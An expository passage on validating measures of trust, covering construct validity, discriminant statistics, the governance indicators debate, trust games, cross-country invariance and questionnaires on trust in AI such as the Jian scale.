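If two midwives independently give a baby the same Apgar score, their agreement shows that the score is repeatable, but not that it measures the baby's health. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before a test is published. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity both need a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. For example, a tester could correlate pilots' scores on an aptitude test with their later results in flight training (predictive) or with an instructor's ratings from the same week (concurrent). Content validity depends on whether the items are a fair sample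 of a subject, as the questions in a driving theory test should be of the traffic rules.

Trust has no accepted criterion and no agreed list of contents, so a trust scale needs the fourth type, construct validity. The researcher states a theory that links the construct to other constructs and to things she can observe, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network. She then checks whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. Mayer and colleagues' model could serve as the network for the bank's adviser scale. It implies that a customer's score should rise if she comes to see her adviser as more honest. It also implies that if two customers see the same risk in an investment, the one with the higher score should be more likely to make it. If the scores don't behave this way, the scale may not measure trust, but the theory could also be false or the study badly designed.

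### Five kinds of evidence

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* lists five sources of evidence about what a score means: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables and the consequences of testing. The American Psychological Association, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and another educational organisation have jointly published standards for testing since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*.

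To collect evidence about content, a researcher gives experts the definition of the construct and asks them to match each item to a part of it. A part of the definition with no items counts against the score, as does an item that falls outside the definition. The adviser scale would have the first fault without its mistakes item, and the trust questionnaire for AI has the second because it includes the familiarity statement. But experts can only judge what an item appears to be about, and can't tell from its wording why people will agree with it.

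To gather evidence about response processes, the bank could ask customers to think aloud as they answer, or could time their answers. If many customers said they agreed with "I would act on her advice without checking it" because they were too busy to check anything, the item would partly measure lack of time. This kind of evidence comes closest to what Borsboom and colleagues require, a process that leads from the attribute to the score. But people often don't know why they gave an answer, and may offer a plausible reason instead.

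To test internal structure, researchers use factor analysis and coefficients such as hierarchical omega to check whether the correlations among items match the definition of what the score should measure. Two clear factors, or items that work differently in different groups of people, would count against a total meant to measure one thing. But a good fit doesn't show what the factor is, and a formative index needn't have any particular pattern of correlations.

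The consequences of testing are the most disputed source of evidence. Suppose the bank pays advisers a bonus for high trust scores, and they start asking customers for top marks as a favour. Scores would rise even if trust didn't, so they would no longer support the bank's interpretation. But if the bank used accurate scores to dismiss advisers, the harm to those advisers wouldn't show that the scores measured the wrong thing. Harmful consequences count against an interpretation only if they result from something the score leaves out or wrongly includes. Good consequences are also weak evidence, because a bank can do well even if it misinterprets its scores.

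The remaining source, relations to other variables, includes most of the statistics that researchers publish under the heading of validity.

### Same name, different method

The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they have the same name. Rotter's scale and the adviser scale are both about trust, but a customer can believe that most parents keep their promises and still distrust her adviser. AgentAudit's Composite Trust Score also has "trust" in its name, but it doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Convergent evidence guards against this mistake. Discriminant evidence guards against the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two scales measure different things because their names differ.

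In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both kinds of evidence in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods. Suppose the bank measures how much customers trust their adviser and how much they like her. Each customer fills in a questionnaire, and the customer's husband or wife also rates the customer's trust and liking. The results below are invented.

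| | Trust, questionnaire | Liking, questionnaire | Trust, spouse's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, questionnaire | 0.65 | | |
| Trust, spouse's rating | 0.35 | 0.28 | |
| Liking, spouse's rating | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The two measures of trust correlate at 0.35 and the two measures of liking at 0.37. These correlations are only slightly higher than those between different traits measured by different methods (0.28 and 0.30), and much lower than those between different traits measured by the same method (0.65 and 0.61). A customer's trust score therefore predicts her answers to another questionnaire better than it predicts how much her husband thinks she trusts the adviser.

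A simple model can be used to estimate these effects. It treats each score as the sum of a trait, a method effect and chance, all unrelated to each other, and assumes that the two methods' effects are also unrelated. The trait's share of the variance is the average correlation for the same trait across methods, 0.36. The method's share is the average correlation between different traits measured by the same method, minus the average correlation between different traits measured by different methods, or 0.63 − 0.29 = 0.34. The remaining 0.30 is chance. A reliability coefficient for the questionnaire would count both the trait and method shares as reliable variance, so it could reach 0.70 with only about half of that coming from trust.

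The correlations in the matrix depend on the choice of methods. If husbands and wives know little about each other's dealings with the bank, a correlation of 0.35 may reflect that rather than a fault in the questionnaire. If couples talk about the adviser constantly, the methods aren't independent and the correlation is too high. Scharowski and colleagues' two trust questionnaires correlated at 0.85, but the same viewers filled in both about the same videos, so some of that agreement may come from the shared method.

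### Statistics for telling two constructs apart

Many researchers have only one questionnaire, so they look for discriminant evidence within it. They often begin with the average variance extracted (AVE), the mean of the squared loadings of a scale's items. For the adviser items it is

(0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.25)/4 = 0.435

Researchers conventionally treat an average variance extracted (AVE) of at least 0.50 as evidence of convergent validity. Under a rule that Claes Fornell and David Larcker published in 1981, two constructs are distinct if the AVE of each is greater than the squared correlation between their factors.

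Suppose the bank adds four items about liking the adviser, each with a loading of 0.7, which gives an AVE of 0.49. If the trust and liking factors correlate at 0.88, the squared correlation is 0.77, far above that AVE, so the scales fail the Fornell–Larcker rule. But repetitive items make the rule easy to pass. If every item had a loading of 0.95, each AVE would be 0.90, and the rule would count two factors as distinct even if they correlated at 0.94, as De Duro and colleagues' factors did. Dropping the mistakes item would raise the adviser scale's AVE from 0.435 to 0.497, just below the conventional 0.5, by narrowing what the scale covers.

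In 2015, Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) as an alternative, after simulations in which the older rule often missed overlapping constructs. It is the average correlation between items from different scales, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale. The adviser items correlate with each other at 0.42 on average and the liking items at 0.49. If items from different scales correlate at 0.40 on average, the ratio is

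0.40 / √(0.42 × 0.49) = 0.88

Researchers usually conclude that two constructs are distinct if the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is below 0.85 or, more leniently, 0.90, so the bank could report success or failure depending on which cutoff it chose. Although the ratio's name comes from Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, it can't separate traits from methods when all the items come from one questionnaire.

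### Removing error from a correlation

The HTMT tries to estimate how strongly two constructs would correlate if their measures contained no random error. The correction for attenuation, a much older method, does the same with reliabilities. Suppose each observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to everything else. Errors then add nothing to the covariance between the two scales, but they increase the variance of each scale, which lowers the correlation. True scores make up a share of each scale's variance equal to its reliability, so

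observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If scales of trust and liking correlate at 0.72, and each has a reliability of 0.80, the true correlation is

0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.80) = 0.90

Without the correction, the scales appear to share about half their variance (0.72², or 52 per cent), so they could easily be measuring two constructs. With it, they appear to share 81 per cent. At these reliabilities, even two measures of the same attribute would correlate at only 0.80.

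The accuracy of the corrected correlation depends on the sample size as well as the reliabilities. With 200 respondents, chance alone leaves the observed correlation uncertain between about 0.65 and 0.78, so the corrected one could lie between 0.81 and 0.98 even if the reliabilities were known exactly. The errors on the two scales may also be related. A customer who hears good news from her adviser on the day of the survey may give higher answers on both scales, and the correction would then magnify a correlation that was already too high.

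Even a true correlation of 0.90 would not prove that trust and liking are the same, because two different attributes can nearly always occur together in the people surveyed. The bank could learn more by trying to change one separately. For instance, it could offer some customers compensation for losses, which might raise their trust in the adviser without making them like her more.

### The Worldwide Governance Indicators

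Political economists have argued over the same problem for countries. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 countries and territories on six aspects of government: control of corruption, the rule of law, political stability, the quality of regulation, effectiveness at making policy and running public services, and voice and accountability, or how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account. Each index combines surveys and expert ratings of how people perceive a government. Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, used factor analysis and path analysis to test whether the indices measure six different things, and concluded that they appear to measure "the same broad concept". In an earlier version, *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology* (2008), they warned that researchers and policymakers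 often misuse the indices by treating them as distinct. If they are right, a donor who rewards countries for controlling corruption may be rewarding a good general reputation instead.

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, who created the indicators, replied in *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"* (2010). Langbein and Knack had fitted a causal model, in which (for example) a lack of accountability leads to corruption, and a measurement model, in which "good government" lies behind all six indices. Both fitted well, which Langbein and Knack took as a sign that the indices were tautological. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that both models fit because they rest on the same correlations, which can't show what produced them. They give the analogy that people with more education earn more, perhaps because education teaches useful skills or perhaps because clever people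 get both more education and higher pay. Neither explanation is a reason to call years of schooling an invalid measure of education.

Kaufmann and colleagues are right that a high correlation doesn't make either measure invalid, and that an ordinary regression can't establish that one index causes another. But their comparison with schooling and earnings overlooks that researchers can check those two by independent methods, using school records and payslips, while the six governance indices all rest on perceptions, often those of the same people. They also simplify the dispute to two indices, where a one-factor model can't fail. Six indices have 15 correlations and only six loadings, which leaves nine checks that the model could have failed. Its good fit is therefore some evidence for a common factor, though not proof of one.

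The indicators' current managers acknowledge part of the problem. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in the revised methodology for *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, call the six dimensions "conceptually distinct" but say that their correlations partly reflect shared sources. This is one reason the World Bank doesn't combine them into a single score. The 2025 revision also lets one question count towards two indices, which Jiang and colleagues note mechanically raises the correlations between indices. For example, development banks' ratings of "transparency, accountability, and corruption in the public sector" now contribute to both the voice and accountability index and the control of corruption index. An advisory committee endorsed keeping all six dimensions because the concepts have remained broadly stable in research and policy. That is evidence about content, but it doesn't show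 that the scores measure the concepts separately.

A more informative test would use cases where the aspects of governance should differ. A government that jails officials for taking bribes and also closes newspapers should score high on control of corruption and low on voice and accountability. If it still did so when researchers built the two indices from entirely separate sources, that would be better evidence that the indices measure two constructs than any correlation across all countries.

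Another critic, Thomas, argued in 2010 that nobody had verified the indicators' construct validity, because their creators had no theory of how each aspect of governance relates to observable things. Drumm reviews the dispute in a bachelor's thesis, *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air* (2015), and sides with the creators, who consider this kind of validation circular. Suppose researchers accept an index of the rule of law only because it correlates with national income, as their theory predicts. Anyone who later uses the index to study whether the rule of law goes with higher income will find that it does, whether or not that is true. Researchers can avoid this circularity by validating an index against predictions other than the ones they want to study.

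### Prediction and known groups

The bank could test its adviser scale against a criterion by checking whether customers with higher scores deposit more of their savings in the following year. Finding no relation would count against the scale. But deposits also depend on wealth, so a weak correlation might reflect a poor criterion rather than a poor scale. If the bank surveyed only customers who trusted their adviser enough to stay, the narrow range of scores would also weaken the correlation. And if advisers saw the scores and gave more attention to customers who scored high, the scores could help cause the deposits they were meant to predict.

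Another approach is to compare groups that should differ. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, because some people go out of habit and some believers stay at home. The scale would have been seriously undermined if the groups hadn't differed at all, but perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because it would suggest that the scale merely recorded attendance.

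Viewers rated the truthful chatbot 2.57 points higher than the one that gave false answers, as they should if the scale measures trust. But a scale of usefulness or intelligence would probably also show a large gap, because the chatbots differ in so many ways that matter to viewers. A stronger test would compare a rude chatbot that is always right with a charming one that is often wrong. The rude one should score higher on a trust scale if viewers have to rely on the answers, but the charming one might score higher on a scale of liking.

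### From a score to a claim

None of these tests is enough alone, so researchers need a way to decide which ones a particular interpretation requires. Michael Kane proposed a method in his 2013 article *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The tester writes down every inference that leads from the test answers to the final decision, then looks for evidence for each one, starting with the most doubtful.

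For the adviser scale, the bank first scores a customer's four answers, which assumes that the scoring rule makes sense. It then generalises from those answers to how she would answer similar items on other days, which a reliability study can support. Next, it extrapolates from her answers on a form to her willingness to rely on her adviser when money is at stake. If the bank replaces low-scoring advisers, it also assumes that customers would trust the new ones more. A reliability of 0.95 would support the generalisation but not the later steps.

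Under Kane's approach, ambitious claims need more evidence than modest ones. A bank that says only that its score predicts deposits doesn't need to show that trust exists. The risk is that the bank will validate the score only as a forecast of deposits but publish it as a trust index, which is a more ambitious claim.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation. It cites work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness measures routinely capture something other than what they are supposed to. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply an approach like Kane's to AI models. They quote Cronbach and Meehl's remark that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They first ask whether a claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct,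 such as reasoning or trustworthiness, and then how far the claim goes beyond the measurement.

Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions that experts wrote in biology, physics and chemistry. They consider what a high score would show, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced the test.

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs most | What was missing |
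|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three subjects | Coverage of the subjects; similar results in other settings | A systematic check of topics; comparison with other science tests |
| It can answer scientific questions in general | Correlation with an accepted outside standard | Comparison with real graduate examinations |
| It can reason in general | All of the above, plus convergent and discriminant evidence | Correlations with other reasoning tests; a way to separate reasoning from knowledge and memorisation |

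The same score can therefore be good evidence for the first claim and poor evidence for the third. Salaudeen and colleagues add that AI researchers have no explicit nomological network for constructs such as reasoning, so they often can't say which other measures a score should correlate with. A benchmark without one could still be useful if its scores reliably predicted an outcome people cared about.

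That exception doesn't apply to a score named after a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of counting a model's harmful answers to high-stakes medical questions. The count may be a fair evaluation of the model's safety in that setting, but anyone who calls the model trustworthy on that basis also has to show that the count covers the range of possible harms and fits the relevant medical standards.

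## What do surveys of trust between people measure, and can groups be compared?

Much of the research on trust between people relies on a single survey question, which asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The General Social Survey has asked Americans this question since 1972, and the World Values Survey asks it in dozens of countries. Between 1972 and 1996, 39.9 per cent of American respondents said most people can be trusted. Economists have used such national percentages to predict growth, corruption and the efficiency of courts, so their findings depend on what the question measures.

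Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, list several reasons why two people might answer a survey question about trust differently. They may hold different beliefs about the same people, or be thinking of different people. They may disagree about what trusting someone involves. One may be better at getting others to treat her well, or one may not answer truthfully.

### Survey answers and a game for money

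Glaeser and colleagues compared answers to the question with behaviour. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a game in pairs for real money. The partners met and then went to separate rooms. One, the sender, received $15 and could send any part of it to the other, the recipient. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. Glaeser and colleagues treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

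Senders who said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But recipients who gave the same answer returned a larger share of their money, by about 11 percentage points. An index of three survey questions, about whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, correlated at 0.34 with the money returned. The students' direct ratings of their own trustworthiness did not predict how much they returned. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the standard questions may measure how trustworthy respondents are rather than how much they trust others.

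The 22-cent difference is weaker evidence than it appears that the question fails to predict trust. Its standard error was $1.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from $1.78 less to $2.22 more, and $2.22 is about half a standard deviation of the amounts sent. There was also little variation to predict, because 71 per cent of senders sent the full $15. Some partners were friends, so the amount sent to them was a poor measure of trust in most people.

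Two narrower questions did predict the amount sent. On one of them, senders who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Glaeser and colleagues tried twelve measures of attitudes, including Rotter's trust scale, so two might have predicted the amount by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, because both questions were about strangers and predicted the amount sent only when the partners were strangers.

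In a second exercise, the students stated how much they would value an experimenter dropping an envelope in a public place, addressed to them and containing $10. A student who trusts passers-by to post the envelope should value this more. These valuations correlated at only 0.16 with the amounts sent in the game. If both are measures of trust, this is poor convergent evidence, and it makes the game a doubtful criterion for judging the survey.

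### Beliefs and preferences

Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013), in *Understanding Trust*, examined both the trust game and the survey question. They had 502 business students in Chicago each play once as sender and once as receiver, with different partners. Senders had $50, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent. The students also predicted how much they would get back for every amount they could send, and earned money for accurate predictions.

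Students sent more money if they expected more back, but also if they were more willing to gamble in a lottery or to pay into a common fund when others did. The amount sent therefore reflects both the sender's belief about the receiver and the sender's own preferences. For example, a cautious student may send little despite thinking well of people, and a generous one may send money without expecting any back.

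Sending a small amount may not involve trust at all, because the student may simply want to share. A student who sends *s* dollars keeps 50 − *s*, and the receiver gets 3*s*. If she sends $12.50, both have $37.50, so if she sends less, she remains the richer of the two even if she gets nothing back. Consistent with this, only students' expectations about transfers of $20 or more predicted how much they sent.

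Students who said that most people can be trusted sent about $2.50 more than other students, though the difference was only weakly significant. When Sapienza and colleagues controlled for how much students expected back, the difference fell to $1.59 and was no longer significant. The survey question therefore seems to measure mainly what people expect of others. Students also tended to expect receivers to behave as they themselves did in that role. This may explain the Harvard result, since honest people who assume that others are honest will both give the trusting answer and return more money.

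Sapienza and colleagues define trust as a belief about how likely someone is to act well, so they treat the expected return on a large transfer as its best measure. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, that belief is perceived trustworthiness and sending the money is taking a risk, so neither measures trust itself. The survey question fits this reading because it is about whether other people can be trusted, not what the respondent would be willing to do.

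The question also doesn't specify what people are to be trusted with. About 54 per cent of the business students said that most people can be trusted. But when they imagined losing a wallet containing $1,000, they estimated, on average, a 35 per cent chance that a stranger would return it.

Sapienza and colleagues cite two large studies, of German and Dutch households, in which trust questions other than the standard one predicted how much people sent but not how much they returned. The Harvard result is therefore a reason to test each question separately, rather than to reject surveys of trust in general.

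### Who are "most people"?

The radius of trust is how wide a circle of people a respondent has in mind when answering a question about trust. One person may picture her neighbours and colleagues, while another pictures strangers and foreigners. Most people trust those they know more than those they don't, so the first person can say yes more easily. If respondents in one country generally picture a smaller circle than those in another, the countries would differ in trust towards strangers even if the same percentage said yes.

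Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, used World Values Survey data from 51 countries to estimate the radius of trust, or how wide a circle of people respondents have in mind when they answer the standard question. The survey also asked about trust in in-groups, such as family, and out-groups, such as people of another nationality. If answers to the standard question mostly follow trust in out-groups, the radius is probably wide. Answers followed this pattern in 41 of the 51 countries, which reasonably supports using the question to measure trust in people generally. But the radius was narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition, and adjusting for the radius changed some countries' rankings substantially.

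Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of people in one country give the trusting answer and their radius of trust is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while in another country the figures are 45 per cent and 0.8. The first country ranks higher on the percentage alone, but multiplying the percentage by the radius gives it a score of 30 and the second country 36, so their order reverses.

The adjustment to the ranking deals with one difference in how people understand the question, but it depends on the questions about particular groups, which people may also understand differently. "People of another nationality" might suggest tourists in one country and refugees in another. Delhey therefore went too far in describing the adjusted ranking as "for the first time, really comparable across countries and across cultures" in The Local's *Survey* (2011), a news report on the research.

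The radius also varies with things that researchers want to relate to trust. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* finds that, across 29 European societies, the radius depends especially on economic modernisation. *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* (2015), which uses data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, associates individualism with a wider radius and collectivism with a narrower one. If people in individualist countries more often think of strangers when they answer, the unadjusted percentages probably understate how much they trust strangers compared with people in collectivist countries.

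### One general factor of trust?

Political scientists also separate trust in people from trust in institutions. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) distinguishes particular social trust (in people one knows), general social trust (in people one doesn't know) and political trust.

Even scales with similar names can divide trust in different ways. Hoang, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified measure of general interpersonal trust*, gave 155 people the items from six common measures of general trust and found six factors. That sample was about half the size that Revelle and Garner recommend, so the six factors may be unstable. In three further studies, they reduced the six to four: confidence in others, and beliefs about others' reliability, honesty and trustworthiness. The last three are beliefs about what other people are like, so they are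 again closer to perceived trustworthiness than to trust.

The supposed dimensions of trust in institutions are often hard to tell apart. PytlikZillig, Hamm and colleagues (2016) report low discriminant validity among positive attitudes and judgements in *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains*. In one of their studies, 12 correlations between factors exceeded 0.9, although in another only three exceeded 0.8.

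Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025), in *A general factor for trust?*, used items from that research to test whether a general factor underlies the dimensions. They surveyed 588 adults in Australia and New Zealand. Participants answered 44 items about the local police and 30 about someone they knew well, whom they had named at the start. The items covered eleven dimensions, including competence, care, honesty, fairness and loyalty.

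They first used confirmatory factor analysis to compare seven models, ranging from a single factor to eleven correlated factors. They then tried two ways of adding a general factor. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects the eleven factors, which affect the items. In a bifactor model, it affects every item directly, alongside the eleven specific factors. Finally, they let items load on factors other than their own. The table gives the fit of the main models. A higher CFI and a lower RMSEA indicate better fit.

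| Model | Police: CFI | Police: RMSEA | Acquaintance: CFI | Acquaintance: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.894 | 0.062 | 0.876 | 0.070 |
| Eleven correlated factors | 0.951 | 0.043 | 0.955 | 0.046 |
| Higher-order | 0.937 | 0.048 | 0.937 | 0.051 |
| Bifactor | 0.935 | 0.049 | 0.943 | 0.049 |
| Bifactor with cross-loadings | 0.994 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 0.034 |

The single-factor model fitted worst, so the items do not measure only one thing. But in the last model, every item still loaded significantly on the general factor, for both the police and the acquaintance. For the acquaintance, the specific factors for fairness, legitimacy and bias explained nothing beyond the general factor. Mancini and colleagues take this as support for a general trust factor, especially between people.

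The excellent fit of the last model is weak evidence, because the police version estimates 550 quantities from 588 people's answers. Significant loadings are weak evidence too, since even a correlation of 0.08 would be significant in a sample of this size. Hierarchical omega would be more informative, because it estimates how much of the total score comes from the general factor.

The factor is also less general than its name suggests. Mancini and colleagues analysed the two sets of answers separately, so each general factor covers many judgements about one target and doesn't show that people who trust the police also trust their friends. Mancini and colleagues suggest that the factor may reflect epistemic trust, a person's ability to recognise when what others tell her is reliable and relevant to her. But they did not measure epistemic trust, and a simpler explanation is that someone who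 likes a friend will call him competent, honest and fair without considering each quality separately. Adding questions about liking and epistemic trust would show which is more closely related to the factor.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, the condition that items relate to the construct in the same way in every group. With standardised answers, every item has a mean of 0, which hides differences between groups. The factor model for unstandardised answers therefore needs another term:

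xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Here τᵢ (tau) is the intercept of item i, the average answer among people whose level on the factor is 0. Analysts usually test invariance in three steps, each stricter than the one before.

1. **Same structure (configural invariance).** The same items belong to the same factors in every group. This would fail if trust in the police went with trust in the courts in one country and with trust in the ruling party in another.
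2. **Same loadings (metric invariance).** A difference of one unit in trust changes an item by the same amount in every group. Analysts can then compare how strongly trust is related to something else, such as voting.
3. **Same intercepts (scalar invariance).** People with the same level of trust give the same average answer in every group. Only then can analysts compare average scores.

At each step, the analyst fits the model to all the groups together, with the relevant parameters set equal across them, and checks how much worse the fit becomes. Analysts commonly accept the step if the comparative fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.01.

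Suppose people in two countries rate three statements from 1 to 5. All the loadings are 1, and average trust is the same in both countries and set to 0, so each statement's average rating equals its intercept. But in country B, the translator used a milder word for "fairly", which makes the third statement easier to agree with.

| Statement | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Most people keep their promises | 3.0 | 3.0 |
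| Most people would return a lost wallet | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Most people treat others fairly | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Mean score | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Because the third intercept is 0.6 points higher in country B, the mean score there is 0.6/3, or 0.2, points higher, although people there are no more trusting. A larger survey would not remove this false gap. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each country has 1,000 respondents, the gap is more than five times its standard error, so the analyst would report a highly significant difference. The same error could hide a real difference, since the two mean scores would be equal if people in country A were more trusting by 0.2.

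If only trust differed between the countries, the gap on each item would be proportional to that item's loading, which is the condition that VanderWeele and Vansteelandt test. The gaps here are 0, 0 and 0.6, so the countries don't differ only in trust. The standard question about "most people" can't be checked this way because it is a single item.

The same requirement prevents a direct comparison between the two sets of scores in Mancini and colleagues' survey. The survey replaced the item "My local police department is a legitimate organisation" with "NAME does the right thing" when asking about the acquaintance. Friends might therefore score higher than the police partly because the statements about them are easier to agree with. Mancini and colleagues acknowledge that establishing whether the items work equivalently for both would require a separate study.

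### Differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the same problem in a single item. People from different groups answer the item differently even though they have the same level of the construct. The groups may be countries, sexes or, in tests of AI models, models from different developers. An analyst can look for DIF by comparing people from different groups who gave similar answers to the other items. In the example, people whose first two answers average 3.1 would give the third statement 2.8 on average in country A and 3.4 in country B. A difference in intercepts shifts the answers of everyone in a group by the same amount, while a difference in loadings shifts them more at some levels of trust than at others.

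A difference between groups isn't evidence of DIF unless the analyst has matched people in this way. In the American data that Glaeser and colleagues report, 44.2 per cent of white respondents and 16.1 per cent of black respondents said that most people can be trusted. The two groups might understand the question differently, or black respondents might be correctly reporting that other people treat them worse. The second explanation is plausible because recipients in the Harvard game returned less money to partners of a different race, though results from a few dozen students can't settle it for the whole country.

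### Partial and approximate invariance

Scalar invariance is a severe requirement for international surveys. With six items and 51 countries, it allows the 306 intercepts only six different values, so even trivial differences can make a large survey fail. A questionnaire about trust in people and institutions, from close relations to governments and banks, passed the first two steps of invariance testing in eleven democracies and came reasonably close to passing the third. That is little reassurance that its scores are comparable across countries with very different politics.

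An alternative is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the faulty intercept differ between countries, keeps the others equal, and compares the estimated factor levels instead of the mean scores. In the example, the analyst would then correctly find no difference in trust, based on the first two statements. But the analyst can't tell from the answers alone that the third statement is the faulty one. Trust might be 0.6 points higher in country B, while people there score 0.6 points lower on each of the first two statements than equally trusting people in country A. This explanation fits the answers equally well, and the analyst rejects it only because it needs two faulty statements instead of one. Evidence from outside the model, such as a bilingual reader's opinion of the translation, would be a better reason to reject it.

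Another alternative is approximate invariance, in which the analyst allows every loading and intercept to differ slightly between countries and assumes that the differences average out to about zero. If twelve intercepts differ at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the typical error in the mean score is 0.1/√12, or about 0.03. That wouldn't matter for two countries whose scores differ by half a point, but it could reverse the order of two that differ by 0.02.

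Neither method detects an error that affects every item alike. Suppose people in one country risk arrest for criticising the police, and this fear raises their ratings of the police by 0.6 points on every statement. The loadings and the pattern of intercepts could still match those of a free country, and the model would count the whole 0.6 as greater trust. Researchers could investigate this by having a random half of respondents answer in a way that hides each person's reply. If the average rating was lower in that half, fear would be a more likely explanation for the extra points than trust.

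## What do questionnaires on trust in AI measure?

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on people's trust in AI use questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is still the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed for automated systems in general. Some papers abbreviate its name to TPA and others to TIAS, so it is simpler to call it the Jian scale.

Jian and colleagues started with words that people link with trust in machines and used cluster analysis to group them by similarity (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*). This produced one cluster about trust and one about distrust, which they turned into twelve statements. Seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". The other five are negative: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, its action will have a harmful or injurious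 outcome, the respondent is suspicious of it, and the respondent is wary of it.

Grouping words shows which ones people consider similar in meaning, but not which statements the same person will agree with. Somebody can feel both love and hate towards her brother, for example, even though the words are opposites. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two correlated at −0.95 to −0.96. These seem to have been ratings of how closely each word relates to trust and to distrust. If so, the correlation shows that the words have opposite meanings, but doesn't rule out that a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

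Researchers who treat trust and distrust as a single dimension reverse the five negative ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all twelve ratings. Others report separate scores for trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues point out that a single score can't distinguish distrust from a lack of knowledge. Suppose someone who has just met a chatbot answers "not at all" (1) to everything because she has no grounds for trust or distrust. After the reversal she has seven 1s and five 7s, which average 3.5. A long-standing user with moderate doubts, who averages 3.5 on the trust statements and 4.5 on the distrust statements, also gets 3.5.

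### One factor or two?

Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 people one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked properly and the other failed. They used the resulting 2,970 sets of answers to compare two models.

| Model | χ² | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 2,857.5 | 54 | 0.157 | 0.887 |
| Two factors (trust and distrust) | 1,256.8 | 53 | 0.103 | 0.952 |

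The two-factor model adds only one parameter, the correlation between the factors, and cuts the χ² by more than half. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to combine the twelve answers into one score. But the RMSEA of 0.103 is well above their own limit of 0.06, so although two factors fit better than one, the results don't show that two are enough. One possible reason for the poor fit is that "deceptive" and "underhanded" mean nearly the same thing. Their loadings of 0.74 and 0.68 imply a correlation of only 0.50, and the actual correlation is probably higher.

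The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70. Correcting for random error, based on alphas of 0.94 and 0.88, strengthens the correlation only to −0.77, so random error alone doesn't explain why the two scores aren't exact opposites.

### Distrust or negative wording?

The five distrust statements are also the five negative ones, so the second factor could be an effect of wording. Some people give high ratings to almost any statement and others give low ones. Either habit moves a person's trust and distrust scores in the same direction, which weakens the negative correlation between them.

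Suppose trust and distrust are exact opposites, and this one attitude accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in each score. Rating habits account for 10 per cent and chance for 10. The attitude contributes −0.80 to the correlation between the two scores and the habit contributes +0.10, so the scores correlate at −0.70. Each score has a reliability of 0.90, because the habit is repeatable. These figures are very close to the real ones. A one-factor model would fail here even though there is only one attitude.

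Scharowski and colleagues offer the viewers' emotions as further evidence that trust and distrust are distinct. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. Negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust. This fits a theory that trust rests on positive emotions, such as hope, and distrust on negative ones, such as fear. But the viewers also rated their emotions on a scale that ended in "extremely", so a habit of giving high ratings would raise all four correlations. If this habit added 0.12 to both correlations with positive emotions, they would be 0.29 and −0.29 without it. If it added 0.07 to both correlations with negative emotions, they would be 0.39 and −0.39 without it. The differences in strength could therefore come from either a real distinction between trust and distrust or this rating habit.

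The average scores look more like a single dimension.

| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with true answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot with false answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car driving safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car that seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

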